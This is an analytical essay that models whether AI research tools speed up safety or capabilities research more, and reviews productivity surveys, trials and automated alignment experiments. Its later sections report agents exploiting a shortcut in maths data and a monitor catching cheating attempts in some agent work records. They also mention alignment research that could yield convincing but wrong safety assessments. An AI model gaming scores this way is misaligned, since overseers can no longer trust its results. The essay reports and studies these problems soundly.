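These considerations can be combined in a simple model. Let c be the increase in the overall pace of AI progress, s the increase in the pace of safety research, and f the share of safety preparation that takes a fixed amount of time whatever tools people have. The preparation that people complete before dangerous AI arrives, relative to what they would have completed without the tool, is

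[1 + (1 − f) × s] / (1 + c)

The tool leaves the world less prepared if c is greater than (1 − f) × s.

The relevant comparison is with overall AI progress, which speeds up less than capabilities research because it also depends on training larger models. If better algorithms account for 70 percent of overall progress, and both kinds of research depend equally on computing power, c is about 70 percent of the speed-up in capabilities research. The table shows what this implies for small gains.

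| Gain per safety researcher, compared with a capabilities researcher | When the tool leaves the world less prepared |
|---|---|
| Half as large | Always |
| Equal | If more than 30 percent of preparation takes a fixed time |
| Twice as large | If more than 65 percent of preparation takes a fixed time |

Premise 6 is therefore strong enough to support the objection if safety researchers gain less than about 70 percent as much as capabilities researchers. If they gain more than that, the objection has to rely on laws, institutions and other slow work. Nobody knows how much of the necessary preparation is slow work. Someone who expects safety to come mainly from technical research might put the share at 10 percent, and someone who expects it to come from international agreements might put it at 80 percent. They could agree completely about how the tools work and still disagree about whether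 to build them.

The model leaves out other benefits of epistemic tools, such as helping ministers understand the risks sooner. It also treats all safety research as equally valuable. The amounts at stake are small either way, since c was only 2 to 4 percent in the earlier example of agents that double reading speed. But developers of literature tools can raise s somewhat by covering the reports, laws and forum posts that safety researchers need and capabilities researchers rarely read.

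## How one could measure which kind of research gains more

Premise 6 depends on a ratio that researchers could in principle measure:

R = safety uplift / capabilities uplift

If a tool lets safety researchers get 1.2 times as much done and capabilities researchers 1.1 times as much, R, the first number divided by the second, is about 1.09. If R is below 1, capabilities research gains more.

R varies with the tool, because an agent that only reads may help a different field more than one that also runs experiments does, and with the period, because models change within months. It also depends on how researchers divide their time between tasks. Suppose a tool halves everyone's coding time and cuts their reading time by a fifth. A capabilities researcher who spends 60 percent of the week coding and 10 percent reading saves 32 percent of the week, an uplift of 1.47. A safety researcher who spends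 40 percent coding and 20 percent reading saves 24 percent, an uplift of 1.32. R is then about 0.9, even though the tool helps both researchers equally with each task.

For a literature tool, R is probably very close to 1 whether or not premise 6 is true. Suppose the tool makes capabilities researchers 5 percent more productive. Premise 6 is strong enough to support the acceleration objection by itself if safety researchers gain less than about 70 percent as much (here, less than 3.5 percent). At that threshold R is 1.035/1.05, or 0.986, so a study of researchers' whole output would have to distinguish an R of 0.986 from 1.

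### Speed and value

Speed uplift compares how long the same tasks take with and without AI, while value uplift compares how much useful work a person gets done with and without it. The two differ when people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

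METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the median multipliers were between 1.4 and 2.

The same work can have different speed and value uplifts. Suppose AI lets someone finish in one month what would have taken three months by hand. Half of that work is experiments they would have run anyway, and the other half is charts and dashboards worth a tenth as much. The speed uplift is 3, but the value uplift is 1.5 + (1.5 × 0.1) = 1.65.

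Comparing speeds gives the wrong R if the two fields use the time they save differently. Safety and capabilities researchers might both work three times as fast, but if safety researchers got 1.5 times as much value as before and capabilities researchers got twice as much, R would be 0.75, not 1.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the survey. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their productivity in METR's earlier research. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The published comparisons are between groups such as heavy and light users of AI, so they don't give an estimate of R.

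### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure gains without relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, 246 in all, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, an error of about 40 percentage points, twice the size of the measured effect. If safety and capabilities researchers misjudge their gains by different amounts, a survey could easily show R above 1 when it is below 1, or the reverse.

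METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

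These biases would cancel out in R only if they were equally strong in both fields. Suppose AI makes researchers in both fields 1.5 times as fast, so the true R is 1. Capabilities researchers keep so many of their most automatable tasks out of the trial that their measured uplift is only 1.2. If safety researchers keep out fewer and their measured uplift is 1.4, the trial gives an R of 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17.

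METR suggests several other designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay. Another is to give everyone fixed tasks, so that nobody can withhold any. Randomising people instead of tasks would also stop people withholding tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users might then refuse to join.

### Asking the staff

AI companies could survey their own researchers, but Anthropic's attempt shows how much the results depend on the questions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

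METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey. The lowest option was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 1 percent gave the same answer as those who put it at 45 percent. The form also asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but thought that such conversations could push people towards reassuring answers. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

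Sixteen people are also far too few to compare two fields. When Anthropic asked 16 staff how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, the answers ranged from 30 to 700 percent. A range that wide suggests a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a natural-log scale. If eight had worked on safety and eight on capabilities, and both groups had given the same average, the data would have been compatible with any R from about 0.6 to 1.6.

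*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, proposes a better version. It recommends that companies track whether AI speeds up safety or capabilities research more. Its survey would ask about each type of task separately, including literature review, and compare teams such as safety and pretraining, which would come close to measuring R for reading. However, when AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

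Researchers disagree somewhat about whom to ask. METR recommends managers and people who study productivity, since they may be less biased about the value of the work than those who do it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, favours employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting. Ideally, Redwood would also have a third party run the surveys the same way at every company.

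### Usage logs and output counts

Companies could easily compare how much AI their safety and capabilities teams use, but a safety team might use less because its tasks are shorter, its budget is smaller, or the tool helps it less. Only the last reason is relevant to R. Usage logs would be more useful if a company gave some teams a new tool a few months before others, in random order, and then compared the teams' results.

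Output counts are worse, because the two fields produce different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. It also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A safety researcher who spends a month showing that an important test is misleading may add only 20 lines of code. Counting papers would make safety look better, since its share of conference papers has grown quickly, but newcomers account for much of that growth.

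Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, with a category for reading papers. This would show how much time each field spends on the literature, but it wouldn't measure uplift and would raise privacy concerns. Existing estimates of that time all come from surveys of scientists in general or from interviews with a few AI researchers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Reporting AI's share of the work separately for safety and capabilities research would help test premise 6. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled can't be split this way.

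### Paired benchmarks

Agents are much easier to test than people, who may refuse to work without a tool. A tester could write pairs of tasks that differ only in purpose. One task might ask for published ways to stop a model from overlooking the middle of a long text, and the other for published ways to stop a model from ignoring a safety rule in a long set of instructions. If the two literatures were about the same size, the tester could compare how many of the relevant papers an agent found for each.

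Such tests measure what an agent can do alone, not the uplift it gives researchers. An agent might find 80 percent of the relevant papers in both safety and capabilities research, but help safety researchers more because they would have found only 30 percent themselves, while capabilities researchers would have found 60 percent. The tester therefore also needs to know how well researchers do without the agent.

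There are also too few safety tasks to pair. Chan and colleagues point out that most existing tests of AI research ability cover software engineering, and call for more tests in areas such as interpretability and red-teaming. Even if more tests are written, testers can only include tasks they know how to grade. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise. A benchmark without these tasks covers the part of safety research that most resembles capabilities research, so it would probably give an R too close to 1.

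Bowkis and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, also warn that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A team in that position would have a large speed uplift, but its work could have negative value.

### Agents that did alignment research

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 show how much agents can do when safety research does have a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score is

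(result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

where the best possible result comes from training the strong model on correct answers. A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that the poor supervision cost it nothing.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for shortcuts. In the mathematics data, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was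 often right, which let them score well without solving the intended problem.

The second experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Each run began with four "librarian" agents writing a shared literature review of earlier methods. Five other agents then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes each time, and checking the score. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

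The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they closed 85 percent, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent on average. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

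The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, but they couldn't test it and try again. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable.

Both experiments are good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research, but they are weak evidence about R because neither included matching capabilities tasks. Comparing them with Epoch AI's test, in which agents achieved at most 35 percent of the improvement from a recent training method, would not show that safety research gains more, because the difference may come entirely from the choice of problems. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a strong existing method, while the safety agents often started from small models that nobody had tried hard to fix.

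The second experiment suggests a cheap way to study literature tools. A laboratory could use the same system on ten safety problems and ten capabilities problems, running each problem once with the librarians' survey and once without access to the literature. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the language model at about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. The 40 runs would cost about $38,000, plus computing power for training. The result would apply only to automated research on problems with clear scores. It might also understate the value of reading, since the models already learned much of the literature in training. On the flattery problem, 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed used a single published technique.

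### How many tasks a trial needs

A trial with people needs four groups of tasks: safety tasks with and without the tool, and capabilities tasks with and without it. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of the time each task takes, because a ratio of times then becomes a difference. The estimate is

log R = (safety time without tool − safety time with tool) − (capabilities time without tool − capabilities time with tool)

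where each "time" is the average of the logarithms in that group.

Suppose the standard deviation of log time is 1, which means that about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. With n tasks in each group, the standard error of log R is 2/√n. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the difference has to be 2.8 times the standard error. So if safety uplift is 20 percent higher than capabilities uplift,

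n = 4 × 2.8² / (log 1.2)² ≈ 940

The four groups would need almost 3,800 tasks in total, compared with 246 in METR's 2025 trial. Comparing two fields takes so many tasks because all four averages are uncertain. Detecting a 20 percent uplift in one field alone would take about a quarter as many.

| Difference between the two uplifts | Tasks per group if the standard deviation is 1 | Tasks per group if it is 0.5 |
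|---|---|---|
| 1.4 percent (1.05 compared with 1.035) | 152,000 | 38,000 |
| 20 percent | 940 | 240 |
| 50 percent | 190 | 48 |

Measuring a literature tool's effect on researchers' whole output would require the trial in the top row, which is too large to run. A trial of reading tasks alone is much more practical, because the tool's effect on those tasks is larger. Testers can also reduce the standard deviation by choosing tasks of similar length and comparing each person's times with and without the tool. But the table assumes that tasks are independent, and tasks done by the same person usually aren't, so a real trial might need more of them.

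### Who decides what counts as safety research

How research is classified can change the answer as much as the measurements do. Suppose a tool gives an uplift of 1.3 in interpretability, 1.1 in the rest of safety research and 1.2 in capabilities research, and interpretability is half of all safety work. Safety uplift then averages 1.2, and R is 1. Reclassifying interpretability as capabilities research lowers safety uplift to 1.1 and R to about 0.92, so safety researchers appear to gain only half as much as capabilities researchers.

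Companies could classify research by the researcher's team, as in the surveys that Chan and colleagues propose. But safety researchers sometimes make products more useful, and pretraining researchers sometimes fix safety problems. Companies that want to appear responsible also have a reason to define safety broadly. It would be better for an outside panel to classify each project from a written plan, before anyone knows whether the project will get the tool. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution by having their agents describe each method in a short paper that nobody could change after seeing the results.

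Even a neutral panel would struggle to classify results that serve both safety and capabilities. In an extension of the August experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct faults in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic describes as about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. This is safety research by any ordinary definition, but alignment training that efficient could also let a company release new models sooner. Anthropic has also published the agents' software, which a developer could presumably adapt to raise scores on capabilities tests.

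The panel could therefore score each project on how much it is likely to help safety and, separately, on how much it is likely to help capabilities. A project could score high on both. Analysts would then check whether the tool's uplift rises or falls with each score, without sorting every project into one of two groups. They could also report R under a narrow and a broad definition of safety. If both values were on the same side of 1, the dispute about definitions would matter less.

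Scores given in advance will still miss some effects, as they probably would have with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Asking a year later who had used each result would help a little, but some important uses take longer to appear.

### What the data support, and a feasible study

The existing data don't show whether R is above or below 1 for any deep-research agent. METR's trials tested software developers, its survey doesn't compare the two fields, and Anthropic's experiments had no capabilities tasks. Anthropic's experiments are evidence that AI can speed up safety research too, but they covered only problems with clear scores, and there is no comparable evidence about conceptual safety work. An R near 1 is a reasonable guess for tools that only read, but it is based on reasoning about how the two groups work, not on measurements.

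A trial limited to reading could improve on that guess. It might recruit 60 safety and 60 capabilities researchers for two days each, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Each person would answer eight questions from their own field, four with a deep-research agent and four with ordinary search engines, in random order. Outside experts would write the questions and agree on the answers beforehand. Some questions might be about whether anyone had already tested a certain idea, and others about which of two methods had worked better in published experiments.

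Graders who didn't know which tool a participant had used would check each answer. They would send wrong answers back with the clock still running, so a polished but mistaken report would add time instead of saving it. The trial would also record how often the first answer was wrong, because in ordinary work no grader sends it back.

At an average of 90 minutes per question, the 960 answers would take 1,440 hours and cost $216,000 in pay. With 240 answers in each group, the trial could detect a 20 percent difference in uplift if the standard deviation was 0.5. A small pilot could check the standard deviation. Fixed questions would stop participants from holding back tasks, and few people would refuse to give up AI for a day's work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems, where they could repeat the trial with private documents.

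One would still have to combine the results with the share of time each field spends reading. Suppose the agent made capabilities researchers twice as fast at reading and safety researchers 1.6 times as fast. If both groups spent a tenth of their time reading, their output would rise by about 5.3 and 3.9 percent, so safety researchers would gain 74 percent as much. But if safety researchers spent a fifth of their time reading, their output would rise by 8.1 percent, about one and a half times the gain for capabilities researchers. A few weeks of time records from both groups could therefore change the answer as much as the trial, and would cost far less.
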